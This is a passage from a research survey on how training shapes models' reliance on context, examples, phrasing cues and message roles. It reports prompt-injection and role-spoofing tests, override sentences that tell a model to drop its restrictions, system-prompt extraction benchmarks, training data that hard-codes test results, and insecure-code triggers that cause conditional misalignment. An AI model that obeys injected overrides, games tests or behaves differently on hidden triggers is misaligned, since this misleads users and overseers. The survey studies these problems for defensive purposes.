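| an instruction and meaningful labels | 63.9 → 57.6 | 74.3 → 75.5 | 82.2 → 84.4 |
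| meaningful labels, no instruction | 61.6 → 54.3 | 70.0 → 70.8 | 77.4 → 78.8 |
| an instruction, arbitrary labels | 42.4 → 58.2 | 57.0 → 71.4 | 70.7 → 80.0 |
| arbitrary labels, no instruction | 44.2 → 52.8 | 50.5 → 60.3 | 58.1 → 63.6 |

The gains were largest when the labels had no meaning. The smallest model lost six to seven points when the labels had meaning, and Wei and colleagues suggest that tuning may have overridden some of the model's earlier knowledge.

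The symbol tuning experiments also included test prompts with swapped labels, where the examples marked good reviews as negative and bad ones as positive. Before symbol tuning, the models scored far below chance because they kept using the labels' ordinary meanings. Symbol tuning raised their average accuracy by 26 to 34 points, but only to about chance. The tuning data had no swapped labels. It taught the models to use the examples when the labels had no meaning, but not whether to follow the examples or the labels' ordinary meanings when the two disagreed.

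### Documents that repeat what the model knows

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) found that popular models relied too much on memorised information when a passage contradicted what they had learned in training.

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that models' reliance on context rose early in instruction tuning and then gradually fell, even though this tuning trains models to use what the user provides. They measured reliance with questions where the context contradicted the model's knowledge, and saw the same pattern across three popular instruction datasets (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat) and three model families (Llama, Mistral and Pythia).

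Goyal and colleagues attribute the decline to training examples whose context agrees with what the model has already memorized. Gradient descent may explain why the decline comes late. Early on, the largest losses come from questions that the model can't answer from memory, and these train it to use the context. Once it answers them correctly, more of the remaining training signal comes from questions where context and memory agree. The model can lower the loss on those by giving the memorized answer a higher probability. Goyal and colleagues tried remedies based on their analysis, but the gains were limited.

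Ordinary instruction datasets contain few examples that require the context. *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share by measuring how much a tuned model attended to the user's messages while producing each reply. At the threshold used in the paper, 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT depended on the context, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. These figures are rough because attention is an imperfect measure of reliance and the share changes with the threshold. For ShareGPT, it ranges from 14% at the loosest threshold to 4% at the strictest.

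Wang and colleagues also hid a sentence in a long irrelevant text and asked eight open models to find it. Most made more errors after instruction tuning. Errors fell when the researchers removed the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. So the tuned models could still find the sentence, but gave less weight to text marked as the user's.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add a special marker to the training prompts that depend on context, leaving the examples otherwise unchanged. Users can then include the marker when they want the model to rely on what they provide. With Llama-2-7B and ShareGPT, the model recovered 70% of the key words in the hidden sentence, up from 34%, but its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general instruction following, fell from 6.5 to 5.7. With WizardLM, both scores improved. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may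 associate the marker with the style of the marked examples as well as with reading the context, particularly when few examples are marked.

A developer can find redundant examples more directly with a partial-input baseline. Before fine-tuning, the developer asks the model each question without its document. If the model answers correctly, that example does little to train it to use the document. The developer has to repeat the check for each new model, since a larger one may answer more of the questions from memory.

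### Documents that contradict what the model knows

Counterfactual documents teach a model to use its context by contradicting what it has memorized. For example, an editor changes an article to say that Jane Austen wrote *Frankenstein*, and the training data treats "Jane Austen" as the right answer. To answer correctly, the model has to use the article rather than its memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) adds a set of such examples, ConFiQA, to its training data to make a model rely more on retrieved documents.

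Training on counterfactual answers could teach the model false facts. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a model, on true or counterfactual answers and with or without the matching document. The version trained on counterfactual answers without documents memorised more of the false answers and lost more of its original knowledge than the version trained on them with documents. When the document already explains the answer, the model has less to store in its weights.

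For true facts, the same effect is a cost. Lee and colleagues also compared ordinary instruction tuning with and without documents. Averaged over eleven question-answering datasets with documents available, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% after training with documents and 57.7% after training without them. On a dataset designed to contradict the model's knowledge, the scores were 72.3% and 60.7%. But when the researchers took the documents away at test time, the model trained with documents did worse. (The habit of reading carried over to images when they built vision-language models on top of these models.)

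### When reliance on context goes too far

Long documents can have this effect in pretraining as well. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained language models with 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters on long books. The context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, ranged from 512 to 32,768 tokens (words or parts of words). Every training run used 10 billion tokens and the same number of steps. The researchers then gave the models short tests with no supporting documents.

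At all four sizes, performance improved as the window grew, then declined. The best window was about 2,048 tokens for SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and for a group of multiple-choice tests that depend mainly on stored knowledge. The best window for predicting the next word of ordinary text was about 8,192 tokens.

A control experiment with the two smallest models suggests that the improvement and decline come from the information in the long windows, not their length. When Uzunoglu and colleagues filled the windows with 512-token pieces of unrelated books, the loss on ordinary text stayed almost the same at every window length. Two other ways of encoding word positions gave the same improvement and decline.

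Across five test sets, the best window was roughly 15 to 32 times the average length of a test example, so longer windows might work better for tests with long inputs. The experiments used models of up to 750 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and don't show which window is best for large models.

They also prove that a longer window never increases the minimum amount of task information that the weights must hold to reach a given accuracy, because a model with a long window can ignore the extra text and do what a model with a short window does. Like the inequality for robots that ignore their instructions, the proof shows that a solution exists, but not that training will find it. In their experiments with small synthetic tasks, models came to depend on the examples in the prompt for operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic or a simple cipher.

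In the fine-tuning experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice questions in law, health, economics and psychology. Each training question came with eight short documents, of which 0, 4 or 8 were relevant and supported the right answer. The others came from a different subject. At test time, the documents supported the right answer, supported a wrong one or were missing. The table gives average accuracy in percent after training with 0 and with 8 relevant documents.

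| Model size | Right documents | No documents | Wrong documents | Break-even share of right documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.7 → 73.8 | 28.6 → 23.2 | 25.6 → 8.9 | 39% |
| 1.7 billion | 68.5 → 79.6 | 40.6 → 37.0 | 32.2 → 17.7 | 57% |
| 4 billion | 81.2 → 87.8 | 54.4 → 49.1 | 39.0 → 22.3 | 72% |
| 8 billion | 84.1 → 89.7 | 57.6 → 55.9 | 41.5 → 23.5 | 76% |
| 14 billion | 86.3 → 89.8 | 64.7 → 58.4 | 43.0 → 28.5 | 81% |

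The last column is calculated from the others. Suppose a share p of questions comes with right documents and the rest with wrong ones. For the largest model, training with relevant documents gains 3.5 points on the questions with right documents and loses 14.5 on the rest, so it raises the average score only if 3.5p > 14.5(1 − p), or p is above about 81%. This break-even share rises with model size because larger models already make good use of right documents and have less to gain from the training.

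The drop without documents is not just a reaction to an unfamiliar prompt, because accuracy hardly changed when the researchers instead gave the models eight irrelevant documents, the format used in training with 0 relevant ones. Training with 8 relevant documents taught the smallest model nothing it could use without them, since it had already scored 23.4% without documents before any fine-tuning. The same training lowered the largest model's score without documents by five points, from 63.5%.

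Which layers are trained also matters. Researchers associate a transformer's attention layers with using the context, and the feed-forward layers between them with stored facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained the three smaller models with relevant documents, updating only one kind of layer at a time. Training the attention layers gave better results than training the feed-forward layers when the documents were right, but worse results when they were wrong.

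Training with 4 relevant documents gave nearly all of the gain from right documents, and accuracy without documents fell less, by 2.4 points instead of 6.3 for the largest model. But wrong documents still lowered accuracy almost as much as before. None of the training runs included a wrong document, so the models weren't trained to check documents against their memory.

Sometimes, though, a model should follow a document even when it's wrong. If a company wants answers from its own handbook, the handbook is the intended input even where it differs from common knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that prompting models to rely more on the context helps on tasks that should use only the context and hurts on tasks where stored knowledge should take priority. Designers have to decide whether the model should favor context or stored knowledge before they can choose the training data.

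An assistant that must answer both from documents and from memory can train on a mixture. Lee and colleagues found that a single model balanced the two best when about half its training examples included documents. Using two separate models worked even better. Questions that came with a document went to the model trained with documents, and all others went to the model trained without them. This approach handles missing documents but not wrong ones, because a question with a wrong document also goes to the model that relies on documents.

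Adding wrong documents to the training data would teach a model when to distrust its context only if something in the input reveals that they are wrong, such as an old date, an unreliable source or a contradiction with another document. Otherwise, an article that names Jane Austen as the author of a Mary Shelley novel would look the same in examples that teach the model to read, where the right answer is "Jane Austen", and in examples that teach it to be sceptical, where the right answer is "Mary Shelley".

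## When do language models follow the instruction rather than the examples or wording around it?

The instruction in a prompt is often redundant, because a model can also infer the task from worked examples or from wording that resembles similar tasks in its training data.

### Early experiments with misleading instructions

Several early experiments suggested that language models hardly used their instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021) gave models misleading instructions along with a few training examples, and the models did about as well as with proper ones. Min and colleagues (2022) kept the examples in a prompt but gave them random labels, which often made little difference. Whether the examples showed which answers were possible mattered much more.

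In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) asked the same question about training. They fine-tuned T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 new ones. Each prompt contained a definition of the task and one or two worked examples. In one version, they reduced the definition to a list of possible answers for classification tasks and deleted it for other tasks. In another, they kept the definition but gave the worked example a wrong answer in the right format.

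Models trained on the reduced definitions did almost as well as models trained on the full ones. Wrong worked examples made almost no difference with up to 50 training prompts per task, and only a slight difference with 200. Much of what the models learned was the answer format. Before training, T5 gave one of the allowed answers 27% of the time and the right answer 13% of the time. After training on a single prompt per task, it gave an allowed answer 97% of the time and the right answer 43% of the time, about the same as picking an allowed answer at random (42.6%).

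Models may still be able to use instructions despite these results. Kung and Peng reduced the definitions but left two correct examples in the prompts, so the definitions were informative but often unnecessary. The correct labels that Min and colleagues replaced with random ones were also informative but often unnecessary, since models had already learned tasks such as sentiment classification.

When a model can't do a task without examples, the answers in those examples strongly affect its accuracy. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as working out which arithmetic operation a set of examples follows. Without examples, the models could only guess. Making one example wrong lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by up to 58, and accuracy fell even when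 the other seven examples were right. In 81% of the cases where the wrong example turned a correct answer from Qwen3-4B into an error, the model had used that example's operation.

Models trained on more varied instructions also seem to use them more. Kung and Peng repeated their test on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 different instructions. Deleting the definition lowered Alpaca's score on tasks with free-text answers from 44.4 to 34.8. On classification tasks, where the reduced definition still listed the possible answers, the score fell by 3.4 points.

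### An instruction against a run of contrary answers

Newer tests make the instruction and the examples disagree. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) began each conversation with a user asking the assistant to give the same answer, such as "USA", to every question. They then inserted 1 to 50 questions that the assistant appeared to have answered with "EU", asked a new question, and recorded whether the model followed the instruction or the pattern. In other versions, the assistant had to write full responses, such as translating into Russian after a series of translations into French.

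They tested 13 models. The table shows how often some of them followed the instruction, averaged over the different numbers of contrary answers, and how many contrary answers it took before they followed it 50% of the time or less.

| Model | Fixed answer: followed | Contrary answers needed | Full response: followed | Contrary answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | more than 50 | 70% | 22 |
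| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Hermes-4 70B without reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

Scores on a hard science test, a measure of general ability, did not significantly predict how often a model followed the instruction. Reasoning before answering helped both models tested with it. On fixed answers, it raised the rate of following the instruction from 2% to 68% for Hermes-4, and from 10% or 17% (the paper gives both figures) to about 65% for GPT-5.2. But Hermes-4 sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the contrary one. Camassa and Shiller also compared stages of OLMo 3.1's training and found that the largest gain came from preference training with DPO.

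Models may resist the pattern better when they write full responses because those responses vary. Camassa and Shiller tested this on three models with two more tasks. In one, the models labelled each question "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces one-word answers. They were about as easily swayed by the pattern as with fixed answers. In the other, they wrote a few sentences about a set topic, which doesn't require reading the question, and they resisted the pattern at least as well as in the other full-response tasks. So models seem to copy a run of short, identical answers especially easily.

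The content of the instruction also mattered. On average, models followed an instruction to answer "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and one to answer "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the largest gap, following instructions that matched its training or the facts 87% of the time and their opposites 6% of the time.

A low score on this test doesn't always mean the model made a clear mistake. If an assistant has answered "EU" fifty times and the user has never objected, the user might not mind. The instruction is also far back in the conversation by then. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) reverses the order, putting a new instruction after 20,000 tokens of contrary history. Models trained in seven different ways followed the new instruction in 90% to 100% of the cases where it overrode an earlier pattern. The two tests used different models and tasks, so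 comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of order.

Whether a model follows the instruction also depends on how consistently the examples contradict it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested Qwen3-235B with examples of addition that used the wrong symbol. When every example used a multiplication sign but gave the sum, the symbol affected the model's answer less as the number of examples grew. When the wrong symbol changed from example to example, its effect persisted. A model can learn from consistent examples that "×" means "add" in this prompt, but changing symbols give it no single new meaning to learn.

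A model can copy a pattern in its examples without learning the task they demonstrate. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes prompts in which every example happens to have the same answer, but the test question has a different one. On a letter-counting task, OLMo3-7B got almost none of these questions right at any point in pretraining. OLMo3-32B did the task more often, but could suddenly lose this ability as pretraining continued.

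### One sentence can undo an instruction

A single sentence can have a similar effect without looking like an example. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse". They measured how likely the model was to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray ..." with each word. Across 870 pairs made from 30 words, the redefinition raised the average probability of the substitute ("letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

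The researchers then added a sentence between the instruction and the completion. Adding "The letter eats crumbs", which uses "letter" in the new sense, changed almost nothing, but adding "The mouse eats crumbs", which uses "mouse" in the ordinary sense, made "mouse" the more likely completion again. Without the redefinition, neither kind of sentence had much effect. They also tried four other wordings of the instruction on 56 of the pairs and found a similar pattern.

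The reversal doesn't show that the model has stopped following the instruction. The instruction covers how to interpret "letter" when it appears, not which word to write for a small gray animal, so a model could obey it and still write "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge this mismatch. Their experiment does show that later text changes how the model applies an instruction.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

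Models can also respond to incidental features of a prompt's phrasing. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, meaning fixed sequences of parts of speech. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts such as a city's country or a film's genre, with a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, then correctly completed 94% of facts in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern from another kind of fact. Replacing key words with their antonyms in the usual pattern left accuracy at 93%.

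This shows that a model can learn to rely on sentence patterns, but the design left it little else to rely on. To avoid hinting at the subject, the researchers made every sentence state only that two things were related. The pattern was therefore the main clue to whether the right answer for a film was its genre or its director.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They grouped prompts from a sentiment dataset by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. With synonyms in place of that wording, GPT-4o scored 69% on one group and 36% on another. Almost any cause of errors would produce a gap between groups chosen this way, so the gap is weak evidence that sentence patterns affected the answers.

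The effect on refusals was more striking. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction from a reasoning dataset in front of each request. When they kept the instruction's sentence pattern but changed its words, the model refused 35.7% with synonyms and 21.5% with random words. The pattern may have contributed, but the exact words seem to have mattered much more.

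### Tags that trigger a web search

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can turn an irrelevant tag into a trigger for an action. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths questions, which usually call for running Python code. They tagged every factual question, then tested the model on maths questions with and without the tag.

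One tag was a line naming a web index as the question's source. The trained model searched the web on 40.1% of questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the tag was present and on 0.9% when it was absent. Even a request to put the final answer between two markers raised the search rate, from 1.7% to 23.4% on harder problems from a set called DeepMath. A model can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly, so tests that only score final answers can miss the problem.

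In the reverse experiment, attaching tags that suggested programming to the maths questions did not make the model run noticeably more code on factual questions. Yang and colleagues note that accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on maths stayed flat. They argue that a tag becomes a trigger only for a tool the model is learning to use well. The tag's meaning also matters, because programming tags attached to factual questions increased searches on maths by at most 3.5 points.

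They also varied how often the answer-marker request appeared with factual questions rather than maths questions in training:

| Tagged training questions that were factual | Extra searches on DeepMath | Extra searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect seems to disappear between 80% and 70%, but each row comes from a single training run, so the exact threshold could differ in a repeat.

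To fix this, Yang and colleagues had a second model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and subtracted half a point of reward for each unnecessary one. The search rate on maths questions fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the tag, and maths accuracy did not fall. But this training data contained no tagged maths questions, so the penalty never applied to the shortcut. The paper reports search rates for maths questions but not for factual ones, so it is unclear whether the model learned when a search is needed or just to search less. Putting the tag on equal numbers of maths and factual questions, as in the last row of the table, nearly removes the shortcut without a judge.

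### Making the right answer depend on the instruction

Designers can train a model to use or ignore a cue on request instead of removing the cue. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) call this focus instruction tuning in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*. They used natural language inference sentence pairs from three sources (government documents, fiction and travel guides) and assigned each source one of the three labels.

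Suppose travel guides get the label "contradiction", and a pair from a travel guide is really an entailment. The right answer is "entailment" if the instruction is to focus on how the sentences relate or to ignore the source, but "contradiction" if the instruction is to focus on the source. The input alone doesn't determine the answer, as with the emails paired with both instructions.

Lamb and colleagues also balanced the data so that the source did not predict the true label. With three equally common labels, the two answers then coincide in a third of the examples. If half the instructions ask for each feature, the instruction provides a full bit of information in the other two thirds, and a model that ignores it can score at most 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3, or 67%, overall.

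In one study, researchers trained three language models with 7 to 13 billion parameters using instructions that said what to focus on, and compared them with models trained on the same inputs and answers without those instructions. The models trained with focus instructions were much better at giving the answer each instruction called for. On sentence pairs from new sources, they still scored over 80% when told to focus on how the sentences relate. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and general knowledge scores changed by at most 0.8 points.

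The skill also carried over to new cues. Lamb and colleagues trained the models to use or ignore six kinds of social stereotype, such as those about gender, and the models then did about as well with three kinds that were not in the training. Most of these tests had a fixed set of answers, and someone had to identify each cue and decide which answer it suggested before training. The method also deliberately trains the model to use the shortcut, so a user can ask for the stereotyped answer and get it.

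### Attaching an unwanted behavior to a request

Inoculation prompting also ties a behavior to an instruction, but it leaves the training answers unchanged. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on data that taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. In one dataset, the answers to programming problems passed the visible test by hard-coding its expected result. They added a request for this behavior to every training prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case", and left it out when they tested the model.

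The method should work because the request makes the bad answers more likely, and, as in the two-feature model, training steps shrink as the model gives the training answer a higher probability. Suppose a model would hard-code a result 1% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 90% of the time when asked to. Training on a hard-coded answer then starts with steps scaled by the remaining probability, which is 0.99 under the ordinary prompt and 0.10 with the request. Training with the request should therefore change the model's default behavior less.

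The results mostly support this:

- In the programming test, every answer in the training data was hard-coded, yet two of the four requests produced a model that solved more problems correctly than it had before training.
- In a set of restaurant reviews, every review that mentioned the ambiance had a high rating and all others had a low one. Telling the model about this pattern during training recovered most of the accuracy that the pattern had cost.
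- Inoculation also reduced agreement with users' wrong answers to maths problems and abusive language in replies to online posts.

Requests that drew out more of the bad behavior before training tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. Unrelated instructions worked much less well, so the benefit doesn't come just from using different prompts in training and testing. Before training, the Qwen 2 base model never hard-coded answers when asked to, but inoculation still worked on it, which fits the explanation poorly.

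Small changes in wording can matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. Longer training may also weaken the protection. Inoculation made two of the six models tested more likely to produce the bad behavior when asked to.

### When only some of the data is bad

Real training data usually contains good and bad answers, and developers may not know which are which. If they add the request to every prompt, the good answers train the model to disregard it. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Wichers and colleagues found that all their requests still produced a better model than the original when half of the programming answers were hard-coded and half were correct. On data with no bad answers, adding the request did not significantly harm performance on the tasks. It did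 make a model trained on the online posts worse at following instructions in general, but not a different model trained on the programming problems.

Tan and colleagues, who developed the same method independently, found a clearer weakness. Half of their examples paired insecure code with an unusual trigger word in the prompt, and the other half contained secure code. Telling the model that it had a malicious behavior worked much less well than telling it that the behavior appeared only with an unusual word. This is probably because the general statement is true of only half the examples, so the model can still lower its loss by learning the trigger.

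Even when all the data is bad, the behavior may come to depend on the wrong part of the request. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models that misbehave much more broadly after training on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code. After inoculation, the models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved again when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even with some prompts that had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Anthropic has used inoculation in training its production models, though with reinforcement learning rather than the fine-tuning used in most of these experiments.

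Diluting the bad data can have a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. Because the conversations looked nothing like the code, the model could choose which kind of answer to give from the prompt's format alone.

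Inoculation doesn't teach the model which part of the request matters. Every training prompt contains a request and every answer complies, so the model could learn to respond to the request's meaning, its style or just its presence. Focus instruction tuning avoids this by pairing the same input with different instructions that lead to different answers. A developer using inoculation could do something similar by adding requests for good behavior, written in the same style, and pairing them with good answers to the same problems. That would require good answers for at least some of the data, and developers often use inoculation to avoid collecting them.

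## How do models learn whose instructions to follow?

When instructions conflict, the model should choose between them by who sent them. Suppose a shop tells its assistant never to approve refunds above $50. A customer asks for a $200 refund, and a web page that the assistant opens contains the line "Approve all refunds". The assistant should follow the shop's instruction and not approve the refund.

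Chat models handle this with message roles. The system message comes from the company that runs the model, the developer message from whoever built the product, and the user message from the person typing. A tool message holds whatever a search engine or another program returns. Developers rank the roles in that order and call the ranking an instruction hierarchy. (Some models have no developer role, so the shop's rule would go in the system message.)

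The model receives all these messages as one sequence of tokens. Only a short marker at the start of each message, about three tokens in Llama 3's format, indicates its role. The model is meant to rely on this marker, but in ordinary conversations the marker is nearly redundant. System messages come first and set a task, users write short requests, and tools return structured data, so the model can usually infer a message's role from its content or position.

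Reading the marker is not difficult. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model only has to look back to the most recent genuine marker, which a two-layer transformer could do. But several other rules fit ordinary training data about as well.

### The same refusal for either role

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on hierarchy data teaches a model to use roles in *The Illusion of Role Separation*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on data built with a published recipe for teaching the hierarchy. The system message told the model to give general advice on a subject such as finance and to refuse certain requests, and the user then made one of those requests. They also added a sentence telling the model to drop its restrictions, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message. The table shows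 how often the model refused.

| | Override in the user's message | Override in the system message |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| After fine-tuning on hierarchy data | 99.8% | 99.2% |

A model should refuse an override that comes from the user. When the override comes from the system message, the right answer is less clear, because the message contradicts itself. But a model that used the role should treat the two cases differently, and the fine-tuned model treated them almost the same. It had apparently learned to refuse whenever an override appeared in either message. The test used only 50 samples, but the usual tests could not have found the problem, because they put every override in the user's message.

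### Two shortcuts

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 harmless examples to find out what models use in place of the role. Each system message set a task, and each user message could be read either as data for that task or as an instruction. For instance, the system message asked whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or hypothetical, and the user wrote "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response was "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the user's question. The researchers then tested the model on hostile messages designed to extract the system message or get past a password check. The training data contained no such messages, so the model could not have memorised what they look like.

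The fine-tuned model resisted many of them, but it failed some that looked easy. In one, the user asked for a grammar check, and the model did it although the system message had set a different task. Grammar checking resembled the tasks that system messages had set in training, so the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. The model's responses stayed largely the same because it was choosing which text to obey by the type of task.

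To remove this shortcut, they added swapped examples to the training data. Swapping the example above makes the question about living forever the system message and the request to classify it the user's message. The model should then answer the question and ignore the user's text. This crosses content with role, much as the company crossed emails with instructions. The table gives the percentage of hostile messages the model handled correctly.

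| Model | Gandalf Summarization | Gandalf Ignore | TensorTrust Extraction | TensorTrust Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned | 90 | 86 | 33 | 33 |
| Fine-tuned with swapped examples | 94 | 94 | 96 | 72 |

Swapping removes the link between content and role, but the system message still comes first in every example. A model that identifies roles by message order therefore gains nothing by also using the markers, however many examples the researchers swap.

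Real system messages often open with general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" before they set the task. The second shortcut showed up when Wang and colleagues put such sentences before the key instruction, and accuracy on a simplified test dropped from 100% to below 50%. The same sentences lowered accuracy much less when they came after the key instruction.

The researchers got a similar decline by inserting blank tokens, and again by changing only the position numbers that the model receives with its tokens, so the wording of the added sentences was not the main cause. The model seemed to treat whatever came nearest the start of the text as having special authority. Adding examples with filler before the key instruction reduced the model's reliance on this shortcut too.

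### A gap in the position numbers

Wang and colleagues suspected that models use these shortcuts because the markers are too weak a signal, partly because pretraining data contains little text in this format. They therefore tried to signal the difference between roles on every token.

A transformer receives a number for each token's position. If the last token of the system message is number 8, the user's message normally starts at 9. The researchers added a fixed gap d, so that a system message ending at position k is followed by a user message starting at

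k + 1 + d.

With d = 512, the user's message starts at position 521. Tokens within each message keep their usual order. Users cannot close the gap by changing what they write, because the software assigns the position numbers.

Without any swapped examples, the gap raised accuracy on TensorTrust Extraction from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Google's Gemma 2. On TensorTrust Hijacking, it raised Llama from 33% to 37% and Gemma from 37% to 50%. Llama lost five points on Gandalf Summarization. Training the embeddings of the markers had little effect on Llama, which scored 35% on Extraction and 32% on Hijacking. On ordinary password checks, the gap lowered Llama's accuracy by one or two points and did not lower Gemma's.

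For Llama, training with swapped examples helped much more than the gap did, and reached 96% and 72% on the two TensorTrust sets. The gap was most useful when combined with swapped examples. When the training data included these examples, models with a gap held up better against filler at the start than models trained on extra examples of such filler.

A stronger role signal doesn't by itself teach a model what to do with the role. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a hierarchy with five levels. They added a learned embedding to every token to mark its level, but this mainly changed how readily the model refused, not how accurately it resolved conflicts. The model learned the ranking from training data that covered conflicts between all ten pairs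 of levels. The data also included 2,000 preference pairs with harmless lower-level instructions that the model should obey, so that it would not learn to refuse all lower-level instructions.

### Can developers patch every shortcut?

Wang and colleagues argue that finding and fixing shortcuts one at a time has no natural end, because new ones are likely to appear in any training set-up. They found only two shortcuts, so this is a prediction, but Edelman and colleagues have since provided some support for it.

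Researchers trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations in which users, tools and assistants each favored different tokens. After training on normal conversations, the model was almost always right on similar ones, but it inferred roles from content. It therefore misidentified a tool message made of typical user tokens, though it handled text that merely imitated the format of a new message correctly.

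Next, they trained the model on messages with misleading content, paired with the right responses. The model learned to resist the misleading content, but imitated formatting now fooled it. It had learned to use structure but not to tell genuine markers from imitations.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which both kinds of message had fooled completely. Training against misleading content raised accuracy on a few kinds of imitated formatting, but only to 36.2%, and had no effect on imitations of Qwen's own format. Training against imitated formatting did not help with misleading content. Commercial models also differ in which cue they follow. In a test of who had sent a message, imitated formatting fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading content hardly ever did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content.

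These results show that fixing one shortcut may leave another in place or even strengthen it, though not that the list of shortcuts is endless. Edelman and colleagues accept that future models may solve this particular problem by training on such examples, but consider the approach brittle.

### IH-Challenge

Another option is to vary the training tasks so much that no single shortcut earns a high reward. OpenAI took this approach in a reinforcement learning dataset, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues describe in *IH-Challenge* (2026).

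They first define what a model should do when several roles give instructions. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the system message. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the system message requires valid JSON, the developer wants the word "kiwi" included, and the user asks for plain prose. Valid JSON can contain "kiwi", so the model follows both of those instructions. A response can't be both valid JSON and plain prose, so the model ignores the user's request. If the user had asked for French instead, the model should write JSON with French text that includes "kiwi".

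Most of the tasks are about this easy, such as including a word, avoiding emoji or keeping a PIN secret. A low score therefore reflects a failure to handle the conflict rather than to solve the task. A short Python program grades each response, because the trained model could learn to fool a language model judge. The dataset supplies the higher-priority message and the grader. During training, a second model writes the conflicting lower-priority message and tests drafts on the current version of the trained model, so the conflicts stay difficult as that model improves.

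A model can keep every password secret by refusing whenever a password appears. To discourage this shortcut, the dataset includes harmless requests that look forbidden. In one example, the higher-priority message gives a password and says that it is not confidential, so a refusal counts as a failure.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this data, mixed with a small set of other tasks to preserve its general abilities. The results, in percent:

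| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the hierarchy, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| Harmless look-alikes from IH-Challenge | 79 | 100 |
| Harmless look-alikes based on TensorTrust | 91 | 90 |
| GPQA Diamond, a hard science test | 83 | 83 |
| Chat responses preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

The perfect score on IH-Challenge's own look-alikes is partly due to training on similar ones. The TensorTrust result is better evidence that the model did not become more prone to refuse. Chat quality did fall, though only slightly.

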